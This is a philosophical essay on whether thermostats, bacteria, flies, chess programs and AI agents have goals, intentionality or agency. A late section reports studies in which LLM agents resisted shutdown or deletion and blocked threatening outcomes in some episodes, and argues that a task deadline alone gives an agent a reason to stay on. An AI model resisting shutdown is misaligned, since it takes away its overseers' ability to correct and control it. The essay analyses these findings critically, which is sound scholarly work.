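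Abel and colleagues base their argument about goals partly on a result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out this empty goal, and an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to pick out a meaningful one. Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule for responding stays the same.

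Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. Even if they are right that agency is relative to a frame, it need not be a matter of opinion. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but once we choose the road as the frame, the speed is not up to us. Some frames are also better than others. Barandiaran and colleagues argued that a living cell marks itself off from its surroundings, and Abel and colleagues use Barandiaran's definition of agency without discussing that argument. An observer can draw a boundary around half a bacterium, but that half does not keep itself alive. The boundary is harder to choose for an AI agent, which could be the language model alone or the model together with the software that carries out its commands.

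### Original and borrowed intentionality

John Searle would object that whether a system has intentionality doesn't depend on how we describe it. The words in an encyclopedia are about things only because the people who write and read them take them to be about those things. Searle calls this derived intentionality, and contrasts it with the intrinsic or original intentionality of human minds, which doesn't depend on an observer. On this criterion, a system has intentionality in its own right only if its states would be about something even if nobody used or interpreted them. Computers seem to fail this test. A chess program has states that correspond to positions on the board, but a believer in original intentionality will say that these states are about chess only because people use the program to play chess.

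In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) attacks the distinction with the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state. If a metal slug produces the same state, that counts as a mistake, but only because the machine's owners want quarters. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. For years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same metal stock as quarters, and standard machines accepted both. If the Panamanian owner chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, a quarter-balboa now produces the right response and an American quarter produces an error, even though the machine itself has not changed.

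Searle could accept all of this, since it is only a machine. Dennett's next example is harder to dismiss. Someone who wants to sleep until 2401 builds a robot to protect their sleeping capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and cooperate with other robots without anyone to guide it. It has to set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon its original mission. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is only derived because it was built to protect its owner, then ours is derived too, because organisms are, in Richard Dawkins's terms, survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve their genes.

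This last step is weaker than the rest. Dennett accepts that genes cannot represent anything and that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, so there is no earlier intentionality for people to borrow in the way an encyclopedia borrows from its readers. But the robot is a good counterexample to the idea that anything built for a purpose must have only borrowed intentionality. If selection could produce original intentionality without having any, it is hard to see why engineers could not. Fred Dretske, who agreed with Searle about the computers of the time, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it from the start. Jerry Fodor objected that no sharp line separates the period when a state is acquiring its meaning from the period when it can be mistaken.

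Searle needs a difference between people and the robot other than their origins, and he appeals to consciousness, which he takes to be the source of all intentionality. That criterion would rule out intentionality in the robot if it is not conscious, but also in bacteria and perhaps flies.

### States that can be true or satisfied

Many representationalists instead hold that a system has intentionality only if it has states with content, meaning conditions of truth, accuracy or satisfaction. Steiner, who rejects this view, reconstructs the main argument for it, which starts from the claim that thoughts are directed at things under some aspect. Someone can look for the Morning Star without looking for the Evening Star, although both are Venus. The planet itself cannot explain the difference, so the difference must lie in how the person's state presents the planet, which is a matter of the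 state's content.

The argument is convincing about astronomers, but some states seem to be directed at things without having content. A man's love for his sister is directed at her, but it is not true or false and nothing would satisfy it. Steiner mentions emotions as possible examples. Dołęga, Roelofs and Schlicht (2018), in *Introduction*, summarise a reply by Rebekka Hufendiek, who argues that emotions are directed at things such as danger or insult, which are too abstract for a creature to respond to without representing them. This reply works better for fear, which can be wrong about danger, than for love. Content also doesn't seem sufficient for intentionality, since a map can be inaccurate without being directed at anything on its own account.

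It can also be hard to determine what the content is. Many animals have neural circuits that are sensitive to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were church fronts and bridges, almost the only things that looked like this were other animals facing the viewer. The signal could therefore mean "symmetrical pattern" or "someone is looking at you". If it means "symmetrical pattern", a fish that flees from a symmetrical rock has perceived the rock correctly, but if it means "someone is looking at you", the fish has made a mistake. Dennett thinks that nothing settles which it means beyond the functions we can discover for the circuit. Function-based theories may narrow the choice, but the example suggests that they may not narrow it to a single answer.

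William Ramsey worries, as do Schlicht and Starzak, that if scientists define cognition as the use of representations, they can no longer discover that some cognition works without them. Likewise, defining intentionality by content does not refute Hutto and Myin's view that bacteria are directed at things without having content.

### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin treat the most basic intentionality as an attitude of the whole organism, expressed in its behaviour. On their account, a bacterium is directed at sugar if it responds selectively to sugar and natural selection has favoured this response. A white blood cell that pursues an invading microbe seems to meet the same description, though it is only part of an organism. It moves and engulfs things much as an amoeba does. Hutto and Myin could restrict intentionality to whole organisms, but they would then need to explain why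 the amoeba has it and the blood cell doesn't.

Schlicht also separates directedness from representation, but for another reason. He assigns directedness to agents and representation to their inner states, and holds that only creatures that can represent are directed at things that don't exist. He allows that cognition may be only the part of intentionality that involves representation. He applies the proposal to embodied agents in general, of which organisms are the standard examples, partly to leave open the possibility of artificial intelligence.

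The flies that kept heading for a band of odour after the experimenters had removed it are a difficult case for this proposal. If they were directed at the band, then on Schlicht's view they must have represented it, because it no longer existed. But the evidence suggests that they remembered only a direction, which did still exist. Schlicht could say that they were directed only at that direction. This is consistent, but it requires us to know what the fly represents before we can say what it is directed at.

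Evan Thompson and other autonomy-based enactivists hold that intentionality begins with sense-making, and so with an organism's concern for its own continuation. Schlicht reports that Thompson also rejects Hutto and Myin's assumption that all content must have correctness conditions. Thompson prefers a non-propositional notion of content from phenomenology, the study of experience. It isn't clear what such content would be in a bacterium, unless bacteria have experiences.

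The clearest counterexample to sense-making as a general criterion for intentionality is a mathematician thinking about prime numbers, which make no difference to whether the mathematician stays alive. An enactivist can reply that the thought helps to maintain a way of life, but so do many thoughts about other things, so the reply doesn't explain why this thought is about primes. Concern for one's own continuation may be the origin of intentionality in living things, but it doesn't determine what every intentional state is about.

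### Agency before representation

Tyler Burge is a firm realist about representation, not an enactivist, and he thinks that perceptual psychology has discovered representation. But Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, grants agency to organisms that represent nothing. His examples include the swimming and feeding of a paramecium, a single-celled creature that lives in water. When it eats, the paramecium turns its whole body so that the opening of its gullet faces the food. Burge counts this as an action because it is functioning, coordinated behaviour that the whole organism carries out and that comes from its central capacities. He does not count the widening of the gullet, because only a part of the organism does it. Coughing and shivering are behaviour of the whole animal, but he does not count them either, because they don't normally come from its central capacities.

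Burge holds that representation begins later, with perception. In *Origins of Objectivity*, he distinguishes perception from merely registering information through the senses. A perceiving animal can represent the same feature under changing conditions, as when it sees an object as having the same size while the object moves away. A paramecium can react to its surroundings without doing anything like this.

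The "central capacities" of a single cell are hard to identify. The nucleus helps regulate nearly everything a cell does, including protein transport, so its involvement does not distinguish swimming from the processes that Burge excludes. Bacteria have no nucleus at all. Burge offers his description as a guide rather than a strict definition, and relies on examples that most people would recognise as actions. This leaves his criterion vague for the simplest organisms.

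Still, his position shows that enactivists can't support their view just by arguing that bacteria act without representing anything. Burge agrees about bacteria but explains perception by representation. Enactivism makes further claims, about self-maintenance or about the nature of minds in general, and these need their own support.

Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, similarly argues that people who think agency presupposes cognition must treat bacteria as either mere automata or full-blown thinkers. He thinks neither description fits, because bacteria are too adaptive to be automata but lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. He counts them as agents because they can respond to affordances, and places them at the simple end of a continuum.

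A more recent proposal, Davoody Beni's *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if one acted in different ways. Davoody Beni thinks this property explains what agents have in common, and intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial systems. A chess program that compares the positions its possible moves would lead to seems to meet it easily. A bacterium that compares concentrations records what has happened, but doesn't model what would happen if it tumbled. The definition is meant to be inclusive, though, so a looser reading of "model" might include the bacterium.

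Skilled action is a problem for the stricter reading. A person who snatches a hand away from a falling knife may not have modelled the alternatives, but it would be odd to deny that an agent moved the hand. Davoody Beni can answer that an agent needs only the ability to model alternatives and doesn't have to use it every time. That answer helps with people but not with paramecia, which Burge says can act even though they may never model anything.

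### Five systems compared

The table applies these criteria to the four systems from the beginning and to a chess program that searches through possible moves.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Bacterium | Fly | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable as a rational agent (Dennett) | Barely | To some extent | Yes | Yes, at chess | Yes, over a wide range |
| Original intentionality (Searle) | No | No | Only if conscious | No | Only if conscious |
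| States with content | In a thin sense | Disputed | Probably, for headings | Yes, perhaps borrowed | Depends on its internals |
| Contentless directedness (Hutto and Myin) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Directedness of an embodied agent (Schlicht) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what counts as a body |
| Concern for its own continuation (Thompson) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently not |
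| Primitive agency (Burge) | No | Probably | Yes | No | Not as he describes it |
| Models outcomes of its actions (Davoody Beni) | No | Probably not | Unknown | Yes | Probably |

The bacterium and the chess program get nearly opposite results in the lower half of the table, but people who disagree about which is an agent could still agree on all the facts about both. The program compares possible moves but has nothing of its own to lose, while the bacterium can starve but probably doesn't compare possible actions. Whether to call either an agent is largely a question about how to use the word. For Davoody Beni it is also partly a question about explanation, because he claims that modelling outcomes explains other things agents have in common. If it explained very little about them, that would be a reason to drop the definition.

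The dispute about the thermostat's content is also mostly verbal. People who refuse to call the dial's setting a representation still agree with everyone else about how the dial works and what the heating will do. Dołęga and colleagues suspect that many disagreements between enactivists and representationalists come from different explanatory interests and ways of dividing up cognition. Hutto and Myin have denied that their dispute is merely terminological. They are right to the extent that their opponents claim content helps explain what a system does. If researchers can better predict which errors an animal will make by asking what one of its states represents, then the content of that state helps explain the animal's behaviour.

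The uncertainty about the fly is mostly factual. Mussells Pires and colleagues found a state that sets its heading, but it is not known whether a fly ever models the results of turning one way or the other. Recordings could provide evidence that it does, for example if activity passed through several possible headings before the fly settled on one, and disrupting that activity made its choices worse. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley suggests a behavioural sign of intentional agency, which is that an animal tries other means to the same end when one fails. Whether a fly is conscious is presumably a factual question too, but there is no agreed way to answer it.

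Searle and Dennett disagree about more than words, but an ordinary experiment could not settle their dispute. Dennett imagines a man called Jones who is unknowingly moved to a planet that has no horses but has animals that look just like them. Jones sees one and thinks what he would normally think on seeing a horse. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about whether his thought is mistaken, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that once we know what Jones's states do and how they came to do it, there may be no further fact to discover. A brain scan would not settle this, because both sides could accept the same scan.

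The AI agent's behaviour is often easy to predict from the goal a user has given it, so it does well by Dennett's criterion. Calling the software and the computers it runs on a body would be a decision about how to use the word. It is a factual question whether the agent contains a state that specifies a goal and keeps controlling its behaviour when circumstances change, and researchers can investigate this by examining and altering the agent's internal activity.

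## Whether the enactivist argument excludes machines

Suppose researchers looked inside an AI agent and found a state that specified a working program and kept directing the agent's behaviour until it had one. Many enactivists would still say that the agent had no goal of its own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has goals of its own only if its activity is subject to intrinsic norms.
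2. Only a precarious system that keeps itself going has intrinsic norms.
3. Present machines do not keep themselves going in this way.
4. So present machines have no goals of their own.

None of these premises rules out representations in machines, so finding a representation of a goal inside a machine would not refute the argument. Someone could accept every premise and still hold a thoroughly representational theory of perception, memory and planning. The argument comes from the enactivists who start from autonomy, and Hutto and Myin have no particular reason to accept it.

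### Language models and the conditions for agency

Barandiaran, who helped develop the enactivist definition of agency, has applied it in detail to language models. In *Transforming Agency* (2024, since updated), he and Almendros ask whether systems like ChatGPT meet the definition's three conditions: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. They concede that anyone who defines the mind by inference over representations will find it hard to deny that these systems are agents.

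They argue that a language model is not an individual in the relevant sense, because it does not produce itself and running it does not change its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. People supply and maintain its hardware. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the system, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which could run a different program just as well.

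Barandiaran and Almendros think the model also fails on normativity. A living agent deteriorates if it keeps acting badly, whereas nothing happens to a language model that gives bad answers. Engineers chose which error training would reduce. The output can look purposeful because people wrote the training texts for their own purposes and later training favoured answers that people liked. They call such output "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded" to distinguish it from purposeful action.

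Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about interactional asymmetry, the requirement that an agent be the source of its activity. By itself, a model only responds to prompts. But its earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can influence what it does next. Developers strengthen this effect when they give a model stored memory, have it plan and check its work, connect it to tools or let it work with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros still conclude that these additions cannot turn something that lacks individuality and norms of its own into a genuine agent.

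They also write that the basic model has no internal states, no memory and no goals. This is true of the model only in a limited sense. It has a lot of internal activity while processing a text, but retains nothing of its own once the text is gone. The claim is not true of an AI agent in 2026, which can work for hours on one instruction. Such an agent includes software outside the neural network that stores files, a record of what the agent has tried and often a list of what it still has to do.

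Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model with such aids to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison works against them, because Leonard plainly wants to find the man who killed his wife, and the notes help him pursue that goal.

Some of their other observations are out of date. They say that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but an agent that runs its tests, sees them fail and rewrites the code is responding to a mistake that nobody pointed out. They also treat it as an open question whether these systems can operate even as if they were agents, since small errors can accumulate over the course of a task. On many long tasks, they now can. An agent repairing a program also does much of what Barandiaran and Rama require of goal-directed action. It tries another fix when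 one fails, stops when the tests pass, and may give up and explain why.

These improvements do not affect the objections about individuality and normativity. An agent that fails to repair a program after ten hours is in no worse condition than one that succeeds in ten minutes.

### Language without anything to lose

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued in 2024 that language models are an engineering achievement that some people mistake for mastery of language. In their view, using language is an embodied activity that people take part in together, with something at risk. For example, people who write "unalive" instead of "kill" so that a platform won't remove their posts are changing the language because they have something to lose.

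Stephen Downes, a commentator on learning technology, replies that he knows nobody who thinks language models are "language-complete or data-complete", as the people Birhane and McGann criticise are supposed to. He may be right, but the point about risk doesn't depend on anyone believing this, because a model that had every sentence ever written would still have nothing to lose by choosing the wrong word.

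*Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues from within enactivism that this response is too easy. Enactivists long held that the kind of linguistic competence language models now have requires the perspective of a living being. They must now either count the models as sense-makers or accept that this competence does not require sense-making. The paper recommends counting them as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body, because the alternative could undermine the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience.

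Enactivists can instead say that people use language through sense-making and that machines produce similar results another way. This view seems to have fewer drawbacks. A pocket calculator can add without understanding numbers, but this does not show that children learn to add without understanding them. However, enactivists can no longer treat a machine's poor grasp of common sense as evidence that it has no concern for anything, since that grasp has improved enormously and the concern may still be missing. Counting language models as sense-makers because they are competent would also change the meaning of the term, which was supposed to depend on a concern for one's own continuation.

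### Jaeger's case against computation

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that no algorithm on a digital computer can be an agent in the way an organism is, however large it becomes and even if it controls a robot. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

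Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate self-production, and cites work on this going back to John von Neumann. His case therefore depends heavily on how hardware and software are related. A cell's DNA contains the code for the enzymes that read the DNA. Those enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, which requires chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and the DNA does not specify. So the cell's "program" helps build the machine that reads it, and needs that machine to do so. Engineers, by contrast, design computers to keep programs as independent of the hardware as possible. A program doesn't build its processor, and the same processor can run a spreadsheet or a language model.

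Computers and cells do differ in this way, but it is less clear why this difference should decide which of them can have goals. A simulated cell eats no actual sugar, so its hunger is only part of the simulation. But a running program is also a physical process that uses electricity and can stop. If the program had to do something to keep that process going, the need would be real. Jaeger's argument therefore works better against simulated organisms than against machines that really have to maintain themselves. Enactivists who allow habits to ground norms have a further reason to hesitate to exclude machines, because a habit doesn't make the muscles and nerves it depends on.

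Jaeger also argues that an algorithm lives in a "small world", where all problems are well defined and its model of the world is the only world it has. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and the problem itself may not be obvious. The small-world description fit systems that only completed text better than it fits agents that use a computer. An agent that searches the web, installs unfamiliar software and gets an unexpected error is dealing with something outside its training data, and often with a badly specified problem.

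### Goals that come from someone else

Jaeger also argues that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, so its goals are not its own. But a goal that comes from someone else can still be the agent's own. If a man goes to buy milk because his neighbour asked him to, he has the goal of buying milk. The same point applies to an agent's whole life, as in Dennett's example of a robot built to spend centuries protecting its sleeping owner.

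An enactivist can answer that the errand matters to the man because of other things he cares about, such as his friendship with the neighbour. If the shop has no milk, he may be embarrassed or sorry. The AI agent's reasons seem to stop at the user's instruction. It may set itself the task of finding a fault that nobody mentioned, but only as a means to what the user wanted.

That is a good account of what the agent lacks, but "own" in the argument can mean two things. It could mean that missing the goal is bad for the agent. The first premise is then nearly true by definition, and the argument shows that machines with nothing at stake cannot be harmed by failure. "Own" could also mean that the goal directs the agent's behaviour. In that case the premise looks false, because the agent working on the program is aiming at something, can miss it, and changes what it does when it misses. So even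 if all the premises are true in the sense enactivists intend, they do not show that machines have no goals.

### Learning from reward

Training might give a machine norms without any self-maintenance. Like natural selection, training keeps changes because of their effects, so a part of the network that no longer has the effect it was trained for could count as malfunctioning. Anyone who accepts selection as a source of norms for the spawning salmon has some reason to accept this too. Such norms would give an enactivist reason to doubt that all intrinsic norms come from self-maintenance. But failing at a function is different from being harmed by the failure (when a heart stops pumping, it is the animal that suffers), so these norms would not put anything at stake for the machine.

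Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward, comes closest to the enactivist picture. Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, compare the two in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own.

A network that learns from labelled pictures cannot tell whether a new answer is right unless someone provides the label. A thermostat can continually compare the temperature with its setting. A reinforcement learner can go further and judge a whole course of action by its results. If it gives up a rook in a chess game and wins ten moves later, for example, it can learn to value the sacrifice, even though the position looked worse at first. It also gathers its own data by acting, much as enactivists think perceivers do.

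Rafiee and Sutton think the resemblance is only partial. In most such systems, perception is still a stage that comes before action, and the body is an implementation detail. Above all, an engineer chooses the reward. If the engineer reversed the reward's sign, the chess learner would learn to lose as quickly as possible and, unlike a bacterium that swam away from food, would not be harmed by it.

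Some researchers have tried to make the reward less dependent on the engineer. One method rewards a system for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, so a robot might play with a ball until it could predict how the ball rolls and then move on. This gives the robot something like curiosity. But the engineer has still decided that learning is good, and the robot comes to no harm if it learns nothing.

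### Robots built on enactive principles

Engineers could instead try to build machines whose continued existence depends on their own activity. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, set out two design principles. The system must generate its own identity, and it must actively regulate its interaction with the world in relation to a limit on its viability. They observe that a robot is the same system whether it is on or off, whereas an organism that stops operating is no longer a living being.

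An experimenter can easily impose a limit on a robot, but the limit doesn't mean much to the robot. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot that counts as viable if it keeps moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add that it must also stay on the left half. The robot would then "fail" whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing would make no difference to it.

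Ezequiel Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to select controllers for a simulated robot. The controllers had to steer it towards lights and keep the firing rate of each artificial neuron within a certain range. When a neuron left that range, a rule altered its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right light sensors. At first the robot steered away from lights, which pushed its neurons out of range and caused their connections to change. Some robots eventually approached lights again, and the same mechanism let robots adapt to other disruptions they had never encountered.

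This self-correction is striking, but Di Paolo chose the range for the neurons. The connection between stable neurons and successful behaviour also came from how he had evolved the robots. In another robot, the neurons might stabilise while the robot kept avoiding every light.

The robot EcoBot-II carried living microbes that turned unrefined biomass into electricity. Its builders hoped eventually to make a robot that could gather enough food for its microbes to keep it running. Froese and Ziemke agree with the builders that this would be a partnership between microbes and a robot, since the robot would not make its own parts. But they suggest that the cycle of activity might sustain itself even if the robot's body did not, because foraging would require power and power would require foraging.

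Other researchers have started with self-production and left behaviour until later. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart modelled a spherical cell that does little except maintain itself. Its membrane gradually breaks down. Material from outside diffuses in, and the membrane speeds up a reaction that turns this material into a repair component, which plugs the holes. If a hole grows too large, the component can leak out before plugging it.

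Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a flat cell of this kind with a flexible boundary. The cell drifted at random when the surrounding material was evenly spread. When one side had more, the cell moved that way, because its membrane broke and was repaired more often at the back. Froese and Ziemke regard the cell as a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own, but it could not adjust its movement when it was in danger. By their account, nobody had yet built a system that both produced itself and regulated its behaviour accordingly. The simulated bacteria of Egbert and colleagues came closer a year later, but did not fully meet both requirements either.

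Because self-producing machines proved hard to build, some enactivists turned to habits instead. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) describes the aim as "sensorimotor autonomy", in which patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves and one another as the chemical processes in a cell do. In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot whose controller made any path the robot took through its sensor and motor states more likely to recur. Under some conditions, the robot settled into patterns of movement that sustained themselves through its controller, body and surroundings.

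*The Problem of Meaning* proposes to model such systems with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes organisms as acting to stay in the states they expect to be in. The framework also fits pendulums and the Watt governor, so the paper distinguishes systems that can merely be described as inferring things from those that select actions by their expected consequences. As an example of the second kind, it cites a simulated bacterium that learned to swim along a chemical gradient. Critics reply that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical relation between system and environment, whereas agency is supposed to require an asymmetrical one. The paper maintains that the two approaches can still be reconciled, but acknowledges that the models needed to show this do not exist yet.

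If habits are enough for intrinsic norms, software is harder to exclude. An AI agent might keep notes between tasks, including one with an instruction to run the tests before changing anything. If it follows that note and the tests catch an error, it might then strengthen the note. If the software deletes unused notes, the practice will last only as long as the agent keeps following it. A single practice like this would be only an isolated habit, but an agent might develop many that depend on one another.

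Enactivists could object that this web of notes isn't a body and that nothing physical decays if it disappears. But if they require physical self-production, they can no longer use habits to explain why eating is a failure for a hunger striker. They would be more consistent if they accepted that persistent memory could give a software agent a weak kind of norm, and then asked whether any existing agent's web is integrated enough.

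### Agents that pay their own way

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest that the agent might maintain its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. Money is another candidate. The developers of *Automaton*, a software agent that buys its own computing power, advertise it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence". According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the agent checks its digital wallet's balance alongside its tasks and economises when the balance is low. Its main loop stops when the balance reaches zero.

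The agent pays for its running with money it can earn only while running. This is much like the cycle that Froese and Ziemke saw in EcoBot-II. The agent also responds to a falling reserve before it runs out, which is roughly what adaptivity requires. An enactivist can object that nothing decays when the cycle stops, since someone could put money in the wallet a year later and the agent would carry on from its files.

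That objection is not decisive, because some organisms can also stop and start again. Dried brine shrimp eggs can go for years with almost no metabolic activity and still hatch when they get wet. The objection also wouldn't apply if the hosting company deleted the files of customers who didn't pay. A better objection is that the agent makes very little of what it depends on. People train the language model and replace broken servers, and they would do so whether or not this agent earned anything. An active cell constantly rebuilds the machinery that keeps it active. The agent does need funding, but this is more like a shop's need for customers than a cell's need for food.

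A real dependence of this kind also differs from an instruction to survive. The agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) received a prompt saying that their primary goal was to survive by maintaining their power for 13 rounds, and a different prompt would have given them a different goal. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated world with scarce energy and reports "genuine survival instincts", because some models put their own existence before cooperation. But when the experimenters told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, the larger models always went. In any case, a character's death in the simulation did not harm the model that played it.

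An informal experiment, *Asking agents to make money to survive*, gave agents different budgets of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The agent with 10,000 tokens kept reasoning about how many were left and combined its actions to save them. The agent with a million explored more widely and submitted five answers in the hope of a $10 tip, but earned nothing. The difference shows that agents can take account of a limit. Doing so does not require being in danger, since a shopper with ten pounds also plans more carefully than one with a thousand.

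### Caring, shutdown and moral status

Whether anything is at stake for a machine also affects how people ought to treat it. If interests come from having something to lose, engineers who build precarious machines may create beings with interests. Current language models would have no interests, however intelligent they are.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, develops a view of this kind from Dennett's late work and Terrence Deacon's theory of how purposes arise in nature. It suggests that a system that really cares has something like a welfare and must be built from parts that care in simpler ways. A company that replaces an employee still pursues profit, but a volunteer club that gains new members may change its aims, because its aims are made up of theirs. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive each member separately, whereas altering a spreadsheet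 could satisfy the company's profit motive. On this view, a system like the Go program AlphaGo has a rich model of the game but only a thin goal of winning. The philosopher Keith Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal and want nothing. The abstract does not rule out caring in non-biological systems.

Wanting does not seem to require parts that want, since few people think memory requires parts that remember. Concern for one's own continuation also seems insufficient for moral status. On the enactivist account, even bacteria have this concern, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to kill them by boiling water. Most people would want evidence that a machine could feel something before worrying much about its interests.

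An agent might also have moral status without being precarious. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that AI systems might deserve moral consideration because they are conscious or because they are robust agents, which pursue goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions. They thought there was a realistic possibility of either in the near future. If robust agency is enough, agents that represent their goals could already be candidates for moral status, although they have no metabolism and lose nothing by failing. An enactivist will deny that an unfulfilled goal can be bad for such an agent. That denial will be harder to accept for someone who thinks it is bad for a person not to get what they want, even if they never find out.

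*Desire homuncularism* also connects caring with safety. It suggests that a system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down, while one that really cared would be more likely to fight. The claim about systems that care is plausible, but relying on the claim about indifferent ones is risky. An agent told to finish a repair by Friday has a reason to stay switched on until Friday, whether or not its own existence matters to it. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested 15 models as agents. When every pressure to block the outcome that threatened them was high, they did so in 24 per cent of episodes. The figure was 12 per cent when they faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. Such behaviour could come from pursuing a task or from imitating the people in the training data. Learning that an agent has nothing at stake therefore would not show whether it will accept being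 switched off, and an operator who wants to know has to test its behaviour.

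## What is known about goals inside AI systems

An agent's behaviour often fits several goals equally well, so people who think goals must be represented want to know which outcomes an AI system represents internally and whether those representations control what it does. Philosophers have proposed conditions a system would have to meet to have goals in this sense, and researchers have begun to find and change goal-like states in working systems.

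### Learning from consequences

Fred Dretske held that a system acts if it has learned to respond to a feature of its surroundings through an internal state that indicates that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. Seeing a red pellet puts its visual system into a certain state, and the bird learns to peck in that state partly because the state indicates red pellets. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that the image classifier AlexNet also meets the condition. During training, a pattern of activity that indicates pictures of pandas comes to produce the label "panda" for much the same reason. But AlexNet only labels pictures and does not seem to pursue anything.

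Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks goals because it cannot learn from the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect what it faces next, so it can learn to choose actions for the later rewards they make possible.

One method, Q-learning, does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward that the system can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the system adjusts its estimate to reduce this error:

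R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the system can press a button for 3 points, which ends the game, or open a door for no points and then pull a lever for 10. With γ at 0.9, the estimate for pulling the lever approaches 10, so the estimate for opening the door approaches 0.9 × 10, or 9. The system learns to open the door even though the button gives more points immediately. It opens the door because of what this leads to, which Butlin counts as enough for a minimal kind of agency.

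This requires less than representing a goal. The system stores a high value for opening the door, but no part of it needs to specify the lever or the points. If the lever stopped working, the system would keep opening the door until its estimates adjusted, much like the overtrained rats that kept pressing for spoiled food. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something more, which can reasonably be called acting for reasons. Such a system could change its behavior as soon as its model showed that the lever was broken.

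By this criterion, learning to predict the next word of existing texts does not give a language model goals, because its predictions do not affect what it reads next. But developers also reward language models for completing multi-step tasks, such as fixing programs, and this training meets the criterion. Current AI agents therefore probably have goals in Butlin's minimal sense. The criterion does not determine which goals they have, since agents with different goals can earn the same rewards.

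### Reasons, desires and coherence

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung doubts that searching ahead amounts to acting for reasons. A person's motor system may calculate the results of different movements without the person being able to reflect on those calculations, and they would not normally count as the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether less demanding conditions would also be enough.

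Dung compares agents on five dimensions: acting for reasons, pursuing goals, acting without prompting, affecting the world without a human intermediary, and planning. An AI agent that repairs programs scores unevenly. It can plan many steps ahead and change files itself, but it usually waits to be given a task. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose a similar profile with seven capacities. They observe that AI agents form their own sub-goals, while people still mostly set the final goals. Such profiles are good for comparing systems, but they don't identify what a particular system is aiming at.

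In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they want anything. They are confident that the models represent the world. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A classifier could identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about desires, because a desire should dispose a system to act in fairly stable ways, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a language model behave quite differently.

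They consider two replies: each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires, or the varied behaviour may serve one stable desire, such as pleasing the user. An agent with one program to repair can want to repair it today without wanting anything tomorrow, so treating conversations separately seems reasonable in that case. But the agent should still pursue the same repair if someone rewords an error message. The second reply is harder to test, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please the user.

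Represented goals can also conflict with one another. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and their friends' good opinion. Unless the person weighs these goals against each other in a fairly stable way, one action will undo what another achieved. An AI agent could have this problem if it aimed both to prevent crashes and to keep a program short. It might add a safety check, delete it to shorten the program, and add it again after the next crash. Each step would serve a goal that the agent represents, but the agent would make no lasting progress on either goal.

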